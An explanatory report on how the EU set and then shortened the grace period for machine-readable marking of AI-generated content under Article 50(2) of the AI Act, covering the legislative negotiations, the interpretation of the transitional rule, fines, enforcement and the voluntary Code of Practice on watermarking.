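# The EU grace period for marking AI-generated content under Article 50(2) of the AI Act

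## What must be marked, and why did the Commission propose more time?

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that build generative AI systems to mark the systems' output so that software can recognise it as artificial. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed giving systems already on the market until 2 February 2027 to comply. The resulting law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), set an earlier deadline of 2 December 2026, which has now passed.

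The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties began in stages. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), a law firm's table of old and new wording, reproduces the original timetable in Article 113. The general starting date was 2 August 2026, with a few exceptions:

- The definitions and the bans on certain AI practices applied from 2 February 2025.
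- The rules for general-purpose AI models (large models that can do many tasks and that other companies build products on) applied from 2 August 2025, along with most of the provisions on authorities and penalties.
- One class of "high-risk" system, mainly AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, had until 2 August 2027.

Article 50 was not among the exceptions, so it fell under the general date of 2 August 2026. The original Act made no allowance for generative systems already in use. From that date, the provider of an image generator released in 2023 would have had the same marking obligations as the provider of one launched that day.

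### The marking duty

The duty falls on the provider. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark. "Placing on the market" means making the system available in the EU for the first time. "Putting into service" means supplying it directly to the user for first use, or starting to use it oneself.

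The marking duty applies whether or not the provider charges money and wherever it has its offices. The Act exempts most free and open-source systems from its rules, but not those that fall under Article 50. A small company that builds an illustration app on somebody else's model and sells it under its own brand is the app's provider and must ensure that the app's output is marked, even if the model's developer wrote the code that produces the marks.

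Article 50(2) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, so that others can detect that AI generated or manipulated the content. The mark need not be noticeable to people. The Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) mention several techniques, including watermarks, which are imperceptible signals in the content itself, and metadata, which is information about origin attached to the file. Providers may choose which technique to use.

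Article 50(2) requires the marking technique to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but doesn't define these terms. In their ordinary sense, an effective mark lets a detector recognise the content, and an interoperable mark works across different companies' tools. A robust mark survives everyday handling such as compression or cropping, and a reliable one produces few misses and few false alarms.

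All four qualities are required only "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account the limits of each type of content, the cost, and the generally acknowledged state of the art, which technical standards may reflect. This matters most for text, because copying a paragraph out of a chatbot strips any file metadata and a short passage has little room for a hidden signal. But the qualifier appears in the sentence about the four qualities, not in the one that imposes the duty to mark. A provider can therefore argue that its text marks are weak because nobody knows how to make strong ones, but it would have a harder time arguing that it need not mark text at all.

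The marking duty does not apply to the extent that a system performs an assistive function for standard editing, or does not substantially alter the material that the user supplied or its meaning. Correcting spelling or brightening a dark photograph would plausibly qualify, but putting a different person in the photograph would not. The words "to the extent" suggest that a product can be partly exempt, so photo software with a noise filter and a tool for generating new backgrounds would have to mark only the backgrounds. The duty also does not apply to uses that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting criminal offences.

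### Hidden marks and visible labels

Article 50 contains three other transparency duties, which people often confuse with the marking duty. Two of them bind deployers, meaning people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers.

| Paragraph | Who owes the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | Design chatbots and similar systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
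| 50(2) | Provider | Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in machine-readable form |
| 50(3) | Deployer | Tell people when an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system is operating on them |
| 50(4) | Deployer | Disclose deepfakes, and AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest |

If a news site uses an image generator to make a photorealistic picture of a minister at a meeting that never took place, the company behind the generator must add the hidden mark under Article 50(2). The news site must also give its readers a visible disclosure under Article 50(4), because the picture is a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Meeting one duty does not fulfil the other, because readers cannot see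 the hidden mark and a social media platform's software cannot reliably detect the visible label.

The marking duty also covers more content than the disclosure duty. If the site had asked for an obvious cartoon of the minister, it would probably not have to label the image as a deepfake, since nobody would mistake it for a photograph, but the generator's provider would still have to mark it. Similarly, a publisher need not disclose AI-generated text on public affairs if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, but the provider whose system wrote the text must still mark it.

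The Commission proposed extra time only for Article 50(2). The deadline remained 2 August 2026 for publishers of deepfakes, operators of chatbots and users of emotion recognition.

### The proposal of 19 November 2025

The European Commission proposed the grace period in a much larger bill, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) (COM(2025) 836), as part of a campaign to cut the burden of EU digital rules. (An "omnibus" is one act that amends many provisions at once.) The bill mainly concerned the rules for high-risk AI systems, which the Commission wanted to postpone until supporting standards or guidance existed, with latest start dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It also proposed to replace companies' duty to train their staff in AI with a duty on governments to encourage such training, and to give the AI Office, a body within the Commission, more systems to supervise.

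The Commission proposed adding a paragraph on marking, Article 111(4). It would give providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text until 2 February 2027 to comply with the marking duty, if those systems were placed on the market before 2 August 2026. Recital 20 of the proposal described this as a six-month transitional period, so that providers could adapt "within a reasonable time without disrupting the market".

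In December, the European Commission confirmed to officials from the member states that Article 50 itself would still apply from 2 August 2026, according to the slides of its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025). *Digital omnibus on AI*, by the law firm CMS, explains that a system reaching the market after that date would therefore get no general transitional period.

The proposed paragraph was also less generous than the Act's treatment of older high-risk systems. Those systems are exempt from most of the high-risk rules as long as their design does not change significantly, unless they are intended for use by public authorities. The provider of an old image generator, by contrast, would have to mark its output by February 2027 even if the system had not changed.

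The proposed Article 111(4) also left a gap, because it mentioned only systems "placed on the market", whereas the provision on older high-risk systems also covers those "put into service". Read literally, the proposal gave no extra time to a company that had built a generator only for its own staff.

### How good were the reasons?

The Commission proposed the six months mainly for providers "who need to retroactively include technical solutions in their generative AI systems", as its explanatory memorandum put it. Many respondents to a call for evidence in the autumn of 2025, especially businesses, feared retroactive requirements, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the bill. They were particularly concerned about the cost and technical difficulty of adding marks to existing systems.

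Providers had to change existing systems so that future output would carry marks. They did not have to mark pictures they had already generated, so "retroactive" is a slightly loaded word here. The change can still take real work, because a provider has to alter a product while customers are using it, check that the mark does not spoil the output, and perhaps update copies that run on other people's computers. A company still developing its product can add and test the marks before launch.

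There is little evidence for the difficulty, though. The call for evidence drew 513 responses on the whole digital package, and the staff document's chapter on the AI Act does not report how many mentioned marking or estimate what the problem costs. The European Commission estimated that the AI part of the package would save roughly €297 million to €433 million a year, but none of that comes from the marking delay. It said it had no reliable evidence or estimate of costs for the measures it left out of the calculation.

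The same document claims that the changed timelines and the transition period would avoid "the need for costly retroactive adjustments". This looks wrong for marking, because the proposal would have delayed the retrofit by six months and spared only providers that withdrew their systems before February 2027.

The Commission carried out no impact assessment, the formal study that normally compares policy options before a bill, saying that the amendments were technical and left no options to test meaningfully. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, rejected this, arguing that the Commission was using a vehicle meant for minor technical amendments to make changes with far-reaching consequences. Its complaint concerned the whole digital package, and the six-month delay to one duty is not the most far-reaching change in it. But the critics were right to reject the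 Commission's reason, because there were obvious options for marking: no delay, a shorter one, a longer one, or a delay for new systems as well. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, later chose four months, so at least one alternative was workable.

The other argument concerned missing guidance. In November 2025, providers had very little information about what "robust" or "interoperable" meant in practice.

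- **Code of practice.** Article 50(7) provides for a voluntary code on marking and labelling. The AI Office had begun the drafting process, and the Commission expected a finished text before August 2026.
- **Guidelines.** The Commission listed its own guidelines on Article 50 among the documents still in preparation.
- **Technical standards.** Article 50(2) mentions standards as a possible reflection of the state of the art. The two requests to standards bodies that the European Commission cited in December concerned the high-risk rules, not marking.

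None of these was a legal condition for the duty. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide to Article 50, explains that the Act is binding, the guidelines only interpret it, and the code is a voluntary way for signatories to demonstrate compliance. Providers could have started work from the text of the Act, which had been public since July 2024. But a company that picked a watermarking method in late 2025 risked finding out the following summer that the code specified something else, so it was rational to wait.

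But this argument applies equally to new systems, since a company planning a launch in September 2026 was waiting for the same code and guidelines. If their absence had been the decisive problem, the consistent remedy would have been a later date for everybody, which is what the Commission proposed for high-risk AI. It did not propose that here, so the case for helping only existing systems has to rest on the difficulty of retrofitting them.

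The European Commission made its best case in December, when it combined the two points. It told the member states that Article 50(2) requires technical measures and that applying them to existing systems is harder and takes more time once the code is complete. The timing supports this, because the code became final on 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before the marking duty began. That is little time to re-engineer a product with millions of users. A company with an unreleased product could at least delay the launch, though that has drawbacks too.

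Even so, the cut-off fitted the argument badly. It treated a generator from 2023, designed before the Act existed, the same as one released on 1 August 2026, after its developer had had two years' notice of the duty. A company with a product nearly ready in July 2026 could have avoided marking its output for six months by releasing it before the cut-off. That is an odd incentive for a transparency rule to create. An earlier cut-off, such as the date of the proposal, would have limited the relief to older systems.

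The Commission never explained why retrofitting should take six months rather than three or nine, so Parliament and the Council could easily bargain over the length of the delay.

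## How did February 2027 become December 2026?

The bargaining began in the Council, where Cyprus held the rotating presidency and chaired the talks. On 18 February 2026, Cyprus asked the other governments to comment on its second draft of the Council's position, which kept the Commission's deadline of 2 February 2027. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) compiles replies from 21 governments. Six commented on the new marking paragraph, and five of those wanted to delete it, which would have left every system, old or new, with the original date of 2 August 2026.

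Poland objected most strongly. It called the issue a "key red line" and argued that hidden marks matter because other people's tools depend on them. Platforms' moderation software can read the marks, fact-checkers can use them to decide which pictures to examine first, and regulators can use them to check whether companies obey the law. Poland warned that a delay would leave AI-generated content "largely indistinguishable from authentic content at scale" at a sensitive time for elections and geopolitics.

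Greece thought the transparency duties were among the Act's most important for citizens at the time. Spain worried about forgeries that could deceive millions of people, especially minors and other vulnerable groups, but told the presidency that this was not a red line. Belgium admitted that marking was technically difficult without guidelines, but didn't think protection against deepfakes could wait. Austria thought that providers had had enough time.

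Germany, by contrast, wanted a later deadline of 2 August 2027 for generators meant exclusively for industrial use, because the code of practice was running late and companies needed time to implement the duty.

None of this changed the date. The Council of the EU's *Explanatory note on the third compromise text* (2026), which the presidency prepared for a meeting on 9 March, lists the text's changes article by article, and the marking deadline is not among them. Fifteen of the 21 governments had not commented on the marking paragraph, which may be why the presidency felt safe leaving it unchanged. On 13 March the Council adopted its mandate (its negotiating position), which kept the February 2027 deadline.

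### Parliament asks for November

Parliament wanted a shorter delay. Its committees on the internal market and civil liberties approved a draft on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. The full Parliament followed on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Both votes were on the whole bill, so they don't measure support for any particular marking date.

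Parliament proposed 2 November 2026, according to the negotiators' comparison table of 8 May, which shows the European Commission's proposal alongside the two mandates and the agreed text. Parliament also cut the six months in the recital to three but otherwise kept the Commission's wording, so its text contains no separate argument for the shorter period.

Parliament's date matches a fallback that Poland had offered in February. Providers of existing systems would have had to mark their output from 2 November 2026, but penalties and enforcement would have started only on 2 February 2027. Parliament may have taken its date from that proposal, or it may have halved the Commission's six-month grace period.

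| Actor | Date sought for existing systems | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | 2 February 2027 | Providers need time to adapt without disrupting the market |
| Council mandate | 2 February 2027 | Same as the Commission |
| Parliament | 2 November 2026 | Same as the Commission, but with three months |
| Poland | 2 August 2026; as a fallback, 2 November 2026 with later penalties | Platforms, fact-checkers and regulators need the marks |
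| Austria | 2 August 2026 | Providers have had enough time |
| Belgium, Greece, Spain | 2 August 2026 | The public needs protection from deceptive content now |
| Germany | 2 August 2027 for purely industrial systems | The code is late and business users need time |

### How long should the delay have been?

Germany's proposal made some sense. If a manufacturer generates pictures of cracked components to train an inspection camera, marking them late does little harm because they won't mislead voters. But someone would have had to define "exclusively" industrial, and files sometimes leave factories. The German draft also contained no cut-off date, so it would apparently have covered new industrial systems as well as existing ones. Germany accepted that Article 50 was important for democracy and should take effect quickly. No other government backed the industrial exception in the written comments.

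Supporters of giving every existing system six months argued that retrofitting was difficult and that the code had arrived late. Austria replied that providers had had sufficient time. This is a strong argument against any company that claimed the duty had surprised it, but a weaker one against a company that had waited for the code.

Austria's second reply was better. It pointed out that the authorities supervising the market can make companies correct a problem without fining them. Regulators could therefore start gently, it argued, without a change in the law. But a provider that had not marked its content would still have been breaking the law from 2 August, and would have had to rely on the patience of regulators across the EU.

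Poland argued against any delay, and supporters of a delay never really answered one of its points. Pictures that users make in September will stay unmarked for as long as they circulate, even after the provider starts marking in December.

But Poland probably overstated how much the marks would do against deliberate manipulation. Somebody running a disinformation campaign can choose a generator whose provider ignores EU law, or try to remove the mark. Marks work best on content from people who aren't trying to hide anything, so a few months' delay is less dangerous for an election than Poland suggested. There is still a great deal of such content, and identifying it helps fact-checkers narrow their search.

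Poland defended its three-month fallback as giving providers time to adopt the Commission's guidelines and standards, though three months might not be enough. Parliament's date would have left providers just under five months after the final code of 10 June, and the Council's almost eight. Neither mandate included an estimate of how long a retrofit takes, so there was no technical basis for preferring either date.

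Poland's proposal to separate the marking duty from the penalties deserved more attention than it got. Companies would have had to start marking in November, but those that tried in good faith and fell short would have been protected from penalties until February. The agreed paragraph has no such split, so the final deal was less forgiving on penalties than the compromise offered by Poland, the delay's strongest opponent.

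Outside the institutions, the debate was mostly about the wider digital package. Most stakeholders welcomed it, according to a European Parliamentary Research Service briefing (2026), but there were concerns about fundamental rights and about upsetting the balance negotiators had struck in the original AI Act.

### The deal of 7 May

Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate the final text of most EU laws in meetings called "trilogues". The first trilogue on this bill took place on 26 March, the day of Parliament's vote, as Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reported. By mid-April the negotiators had agreed on several points, mostly technical, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council agree on technical points of AI Omnibus*.

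Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks. Reuters (2026) described the rules as watered-down and cited critics who saw Europe "caving in to Big Tech". That criticism doesn't fit the marking deadline well, because the negotiators shortened the delay the Commission had proposed.

The new date was 2 December 2026, one month later than Parliament had wanted and two months earlier than the Council had wanted. A new ban on AI systems that make intimate deepfakes would take effect the same day. The Council's mandate had set 2 February 2027 for that ban too, so both dates moved two months earlier. This suggests that the negotiators wanted one date for both measures and did not base the four-month grace period on an estimate of how long marking would take.

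### Three months or four?

Recital 38 of the adopted law replaces the European Commission's six-month period with four months, which matches the time from 2 August to 2 December. However, the Council's press release of 29 June announced a cut "from 6 months to 3 months" and gave the 2 December deadline in the same sentence. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) republished the release unchanged under the title *Artificial Intelligence*.

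Agence Europe had made the mistake before that press release. Its report on the provisional agreement described a reduction from six months to three and put the deadline in December "next year", which would have been 2027. Other summaries got it right, including William Fry's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached*, which described a four-month compromise between the Commission's six months and Parliament's three.

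The "three" almost certainly came from Parliament's mandate, the only negotiating text that contains that figure. Three months would have been correct for 2 November. Somebody probably updated the date after the final round of talks and forgot to change the number beside it. The error has no legal effect, because the binding paragraph gives a calendar date and a press release cannot change it.

A more serious uncertainty was whether the delay covered all systems or only those already on the market before 2 August. Soon after the deal, the law firm Simmons & Simmons listed this among its open points in *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act*. Some summaries, such as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, made this worse by reporting a delay to the watermarking obligations without limiting it to existing systems. A company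 planning an autumn launch could have concluded from this that it had until December.

The Commission's proposal, both negotiating mandates and the agreed text all limited the extra time to systems placed on the market before 2 August 2026, so the negotiators disagreed only about the end date. By July, Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), another law firm's summary, told clients that newer systems had to comply from 2 August.

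### Adoption, with six days to spare

The institutions had less than three months to turn the provisional deal into a regulation, so they used a common shortcut. On 13 May the member states' ambassadors approved the deal (Agence Europe, *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package*, 2026), and the Council promised Parliament by letter that it would accept the text if Parliament adopted it unchanged. The Council could then approve it without a second round of amendments.

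The remaining steps followed quickly:

- **16 June:** Parliament adopted the agreed text, which replaced its amendments of 26 March.
- **29 June:** The Council adopted it.
- **8 July:** Parliament and the Council signed the act in Strasbourg.
- **24 July:** The EU published it in its Official Journal as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.
- **27 July:** The regulation entered into force.

Parliament's final vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Digital Watch's *European Parliament backs AI Act simplification and nudifier app ban*. Only 23 members had abstained in March, so enthusiasm for the whole package had fallen, though it's unclear from the totals whether marking was a reason. The data protection authorities had delivered their joint opinion on the bill on 20 January.

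The regulation took effect three days after publication, whereas new EU laws often take twenty. Recital 46 attributes the shorter period to the "imminent general application" of the AI Act on 2 August. If the regulation had not taken effect by that date, the original Act would have applied as written to both old and new systems, despite the political agreement reached in May.

If the amendment had arrived in mid-September instead, existing systems would still have gained time until 2 December, but their providers would have been in breach of the law for six weeks unless the legislators had backdated the change. Regulators would probably not have rushed to fine anyone for those weeks, but companies could not have counted on that. Careful ones would have had to finish their marking by August, which would have defeated the purpose of the extra time.

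The same act included the delay for high-risk AI, which had to meet the same deadline and had far more at stake. According to the Council's press release, the legislators gave that delay "utmost priority", and the marking provision benefited from the urgency. A separate four-month extension for one paragraph might well have come too late to be useful.

Finland had warned in February that companies needed to know the rules well before August. The deal of 7 May gave them about twelve weeks' notice of the likely outcome, but it became legally certain only six days before the marking duty began.

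## Which systems got the extra time, and what can authorities do now?

Article 111(4) of the AI Act sets out the grace period in one sentence, which the European Commission drafted and the legislators adopted with an earlier deadline. It covers providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text, "including general-purpose AI systems", if the systems were on the EU market before 2 August 2026. Those providers had to "take the necessary steps" to comply with the marking duty by 2 December 2026.

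The main official aid to interpreting that sentence is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The Commission published them on 20 July, less than a fortnight before Article 50 began to apply, as the law firm William Fry's note *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) pointed out. At that stage the Commission had approved only their content. Its covering document, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), said the Guidelines would apply once the Commission had formally adopted them in every language.

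The translations are now on the European Commission's download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), though its list of languages omits Romanian, perhaps by oversight. The page was last updated on 5 November, which is probably when the Guidelines were formally adopted, but it gives no adoption date, so this still needs confirming in the Official Journal. For most of the grace period, then, companies were relying on a text that was not formally in effect. This mattered less because the Guidelines are not binding even when adopted, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

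### The wording, phrase by phrase

The grace period covered providers but not deployers, so a newspaper that published a deepfake in September still had to label it. The European Commission also treats a company as the provider of a new system if it modifies another firm's generator, for example with new training data, and puts the result into service under its own name.

**"Including general-purpose AI systems".** A general-purpose AI system is a product that can serve many purposes, such as a chatbot, and that runs on a general-purpose AI model. Article 50 covers the product, not the model. The Commission encourages model developers to build in marks, but doesn't think Article 50 obliges them to. Whether a product got the grace period therefore depends on its own launch date, not the age of its model.

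Only systems placed on the EU market before 2 August 2026 got the extra time. A generator that Americans had used since 2023 but that reached Europe in September 2026 did not qualify.

The Act also binds some foreign providers that never offer their system in the EU but whose output people use there. Read literally, Article 111(4) gave these providers no extra time, because they had not launched in the EU before the cut-off. A company with weaker ties to Europe would then have had to start marking four months before a competitor that sold its product there. The Commission's explanation of the grace period doesn't address this case.

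The European Commission reads "take the necessary steps" strictly. According to its questions and answers, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers of existing systems must comply from 2 December, although the phrase alone might suggest that they only had to be working on the problem by then. A company with a half-finished retrofit is now in breach, but its efforts may reduce any fine.

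The extra time applied only to Article 50(2). The provider of a chatbot that also generates pictures had to make sure from 2 August that users knew they were dealing with AI, but could wait until December to mark the text and pictures. Article 111(2) gives separate relief to older high-risk systems, but the European Commission explains that this covers only the high-risk rules, so those systems must still mark any content they generate.

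### Generators built for a company's own staff

The Commission's proposal mentioned only systems placed on the market, and the negotiations did not add systems put into service. A bank that builds an image generator for its own marketing team puts the system into service but never places it on the market. The bank is still a provider and has to mark the images, but it is unclear whether it had until December to comply.

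In its Guidelines, the European Commission assumed that the grace period covers systems "placed on the market or put into service" before 2 August, but its questions and answers mention only systems placed on the market.

The wording of the law favours the stricter answer. The Digital Omnibus on AI rewrote Article 111(2) in the same amendment that added Article 111(4), and Article 111(2) does cover systems put into service. A court would probably ask why the legislators included those words in one paragraph but not the other. Recital 38 doesn't help the bank much, because it too refers only to the market. Its stated aim of letting providers adapt without disrupting the market has little to do with an internal tool.

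Under the strict reading, though, a public generator with millions of users could leave its pictures unmarked until December, while the bank's private one could not. The legislators probably didn't intend this. An authority that follows the Guidelines would be unlikely to fine the bank, but the bank could not have been certain of that in August.

Some internal tools don't have to mark their output. The Commission makes an exception for strictly technical output, such as engineering designs but not marketing pictures, if only a limited group of professionals will see it and the company has safeguards against it leaving the organisation.

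### Updated systems and older pictures

Under Article 111(2), older high-risk systems do not have to comply until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Recital 39 dates such a system from the day the first unit of its type and model reached the market or entered service, so a manufacturer can keep selling identical units after the cut-off.

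Recital 39 is expressly about Article 111(2), so it doesn't settle whether each copy of a generative system gets its own date. EU product law normally treats each individual item as placed on the market separately. Suppose a manufacturer sold a phone with a built-in image generator in July and an identical phone in October. Recital 39's approach would date both from July, but the normal rule would date the October phone from October. July is the more sensible date for both, because recital 38 refers to providers who had "already placed their systems on the market" and it would be strange to require different software in two identical phones. The question hardly arises for an online service, because new and old customers use the same system.

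Updates are a bigger problem because providers change generative systems constantly. Article 111(4) has no clause on design changes, and the Commission's explanation of the grace period doesn't mention them. The Commission refers readers to the Blue Guide, its general handbook on EU product rules, for the meaning of "placed on the market". Under those rules, a product can count as new if someone changes it heavily enough.

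The better reading is that an ordinary update did not end the grace period. The legislators wrote a rule on design changes for high-risk systems but included none in the paragraph on marking. They also had less need for one there, since the extra time lasted only four months. If every update had ended it, hardly any chat service would have kept its extra time until December. But a provider that released a completely different product under an old name in September would have had a weak claim to the extra time.

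The Commission says providers don't have to go back and mark content that their systems generated before 2 August 2026. But the labelling duty for AI-generated text on matters of public interest applies to anything published on or after that date, even if the text was generated earlier.

The Guidelines do not expressly cover output that existing systems generated between August and December. It almost certainly needs no mark now, because the provider had no duty to add one at the time and usually can't retrieve a file that a user has downloaded. The answer is slightly less clear for a picture that a user made in October, left in the provider's online gallery and downloads in January. The provider could easily add a mark at that point, but nothing in Article 111(4) clearly requires it.

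### Four cases

| System | Marking due from | Settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Image generator launched in the EU in March 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Image generator launched in the EU on 10 August 2026 | 10 August 2026 | Yes |
| Chat service from 2024 whose provider replaced the model in October 2026 | Probably 2 December 2026, otherwise the day of the replacement | No |
| Product that a company sells under its own name on another firm's model | 2 December 2026 if the product was on the EU market before 2 August, otherwise its launch date | Yes, apart from the doubts about updates |

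The August generator needed working marks on its first day. The March one could go on producing unmarked pictures for another 16 weeks.

The chat service is the difficult case. In the provider's favour, the Act distinguishes a system from its model, and the service kept its name, interface and customers. However, the model writes the text, so replacing it changes what Article 50(2) regulates. The October replacement was also a good opportunity to add marks, since the European Commission accepts marking built into the model. An authority that considered the result a new system could object to every unmarked answer between the replacement and 2 December.

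In the last case, the company selling the product may rely on marks that the model's developer adds, but it must be able to show that those marks satisfy Article 50(2).

Suppose a start-up launched a writing app in September using a model from 2024. The model's developer had no marking duty for the model itself and had until December to add marks to its own chatbot's output, so the start-up may have had no existing marks to rely on. It would have had to build or buy a marking system before launch, while the much larger company supplying its model still had time to comply.

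### The fines

A provider that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a group with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. The Digital Omnibus on AI extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the small and medium-sized category but are not yet large. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now faces a fine of at most €3 million instead of €15 million. The Guidelines still describe the lower cap as applying only to small and medium-sized companies, but the law prevails. EU institutions and agencies can be fined up to €750,000.

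Authorities have to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate and how well the company cooperated. A provider that finishes its retrofit two weeks late therefore has a much stronger case for leniency than one that never started. National penalty rules can also include warnings and other non-monetary measures.

Some Chinese-language reports gave the maximum fine for unmarked content as 7% of turnover, according to *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. They confused the marking duty with the ban on AI systems that make intimate deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, which took effect on the same day. That ban carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

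### National authorities and the AI Office

National market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU rules, enforce Article 50 by default. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises the providers of two kinds of system:

- systems built on a general-purpose AI model, if the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system
- systems that form all or part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services

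The rule on shared developers has exceptions. For example, national authorities remain responsible for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, and for certain systems that police forces and financial institutions provide. The European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible for the EU's own institutions.

The AI Office supervises some of the most widely used generators in Europe, because companies such as OpenAI and Google run chat services on their own models. In its questions and answers, the European Commission calls the office's role "limited", which may be true of the number of companies but understates the role's importance. The office would also supervise the chat service from 2024 if the provider had made the new model itself. The start-up with the writing app would normally answer to a national authority.

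The AI Office can act on its own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. If a national authority sends it a reasoned request, the AI Office has up to four months to announce that it will act or explain why it won't. It can demand documents, enter a company's offices, copy records, question staff and order the company to give it access to an AI system.

If the AI Office has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, it can open an investigation and must notify the company when it does. The company can then offer commitments, such as adding watermarks to its video output by a certain date. The AI Office can make these commitments binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or gave false information, or if the facts change materially. Binding commitments seem a likely outcome for a provider that is merely late, since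 they get the marks in place without a long dispute.

If the company makes no acceptable offer, the AI Office must send it preliminary findings before ruling that there was a breach. The decision can include a fine and an order to fix the system within a reasonable time.

A company that ignores such an order risks periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. For the group with a turnover of €10 billion, that would be about €1.4 million a day. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase both fines and periodic penalties.

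The AI Office has five years to use these powers. If a breach continues, the five years start only when the breach ends. In 2030, the AI Office could therefore in principle still investigate the doubtful cases from the autumn of 2026, such as whether a chat service with a new model should have marked its answers that October.

### The first days after the deadline

It is too early to tell how strictly authorities will enforce the deadline. 凤凰网's article of 2 December named no company under investigation, but that doesn't mean everyone complied. Authorities need time to test systems, and the AI Office has to publish its decisions on commitments and breaches but doesn't have to announce when it opens an investigation.

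Poland, which had opposed any delay to the marking duty, offers the clearest sign of national preparation. 凤凰网, citing the Polish digital ministry, reported that an AI office under the ministry began work on 28 October, and called it the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up. The office can inspect companies, order them to correct problems or stop using a system, and impose fines. The report is second-hand, and "first" may depend on what counts as fully set up, but if it's even roughly right, most governments were not ready five weeks before the deadline.

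The legislators knew about this problem in July, when they gave the late creation of national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, by 16 months for some systems and a year for others (recital 40 of the Digital Omnibus on AI). The marking duty, which many of the same authorities have to enforce, was postponed by only four months, and only for existing systems. The legislators also told the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, which suggests they were not sure it had enough. For now, a small provider in a country without a working authority could probably leave its output unmarked for some time before anyone asked about it.

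## How does the code of practice fit with the deadline?

An authority checking a provider's marks will probably start from the voluntary Code. The Commission's Guidelines describe the Code as the only practical framework with EU-wide recognition for showing compliance, as Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri note in *Watermarking* (2026).

The AI Office launched the drafting of the code in September 2025. It appointed six independent experts, who consulted more than 187 participants over three rounds, according to the questions and answers on the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The last column of the table below applies only to systems with the grace period.

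| Step | Date | Days before 2 August | Days before 2 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 17 December 2025 | 228 | 350 |
| Second draft | 5 March 2026 | 150 | 272 |
| Final Code | 10 June 2026 | 53 | 175 |
| Commission finds the Code adequate | 8 July 2026 | 25 | 147 |
| AI Board, which represents the member states, agrees | 9 July 2026 | 24 | 146 |

The grace period more than tripled the time between the final Code and the deadline for providers of existing systems. They could also start preparing before the Code was final. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), the second draft already contained the central requirement, a combination of secured metadata and watermarking.

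Most of the later changes made the work easier. The law firm Cooley (2026) reported that the March draft required metadata to include an identifier that other marks could refer to, as well as directions to the provider's detector. The final Code requires neither. A company that started in March might have built more than it needed, but its work would still have been useful, so it effectively had closer to nine months than six to prepare.

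### What signatories promise

The European Commission's final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) commits its signatories to marking images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs with both a watermark and signed metadata recording that AI generated or manipulated the content. Other companies' software can easily read the metadata, but a screenshot removes it. A good watermark survives a screenshot, but only a matching detector can find it.

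The Code sets criteria for metadata but doesn't name a technology. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, thinks the only technology that meets them is C2PA, an open standard for recording where a file came from.

Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Signatories must add one to text longer than 200 tokens (words or word fragments), which is roughly 150 words in English.

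Signatories also make promises about what happens after they mark the content:

- **Detection.** They must offer a free detector, although providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if the detector is expensive to run. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers always get free access. Signatories may restrict detectors for plain text to verified experts, because the results can mislead.
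- **Testing.** They must test their marks before launch and regularly afterwards. The tests cover ordinary changes, such as cropping, compression, paraphrasing and translation, as well as deliberate attacks. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies may use their own.
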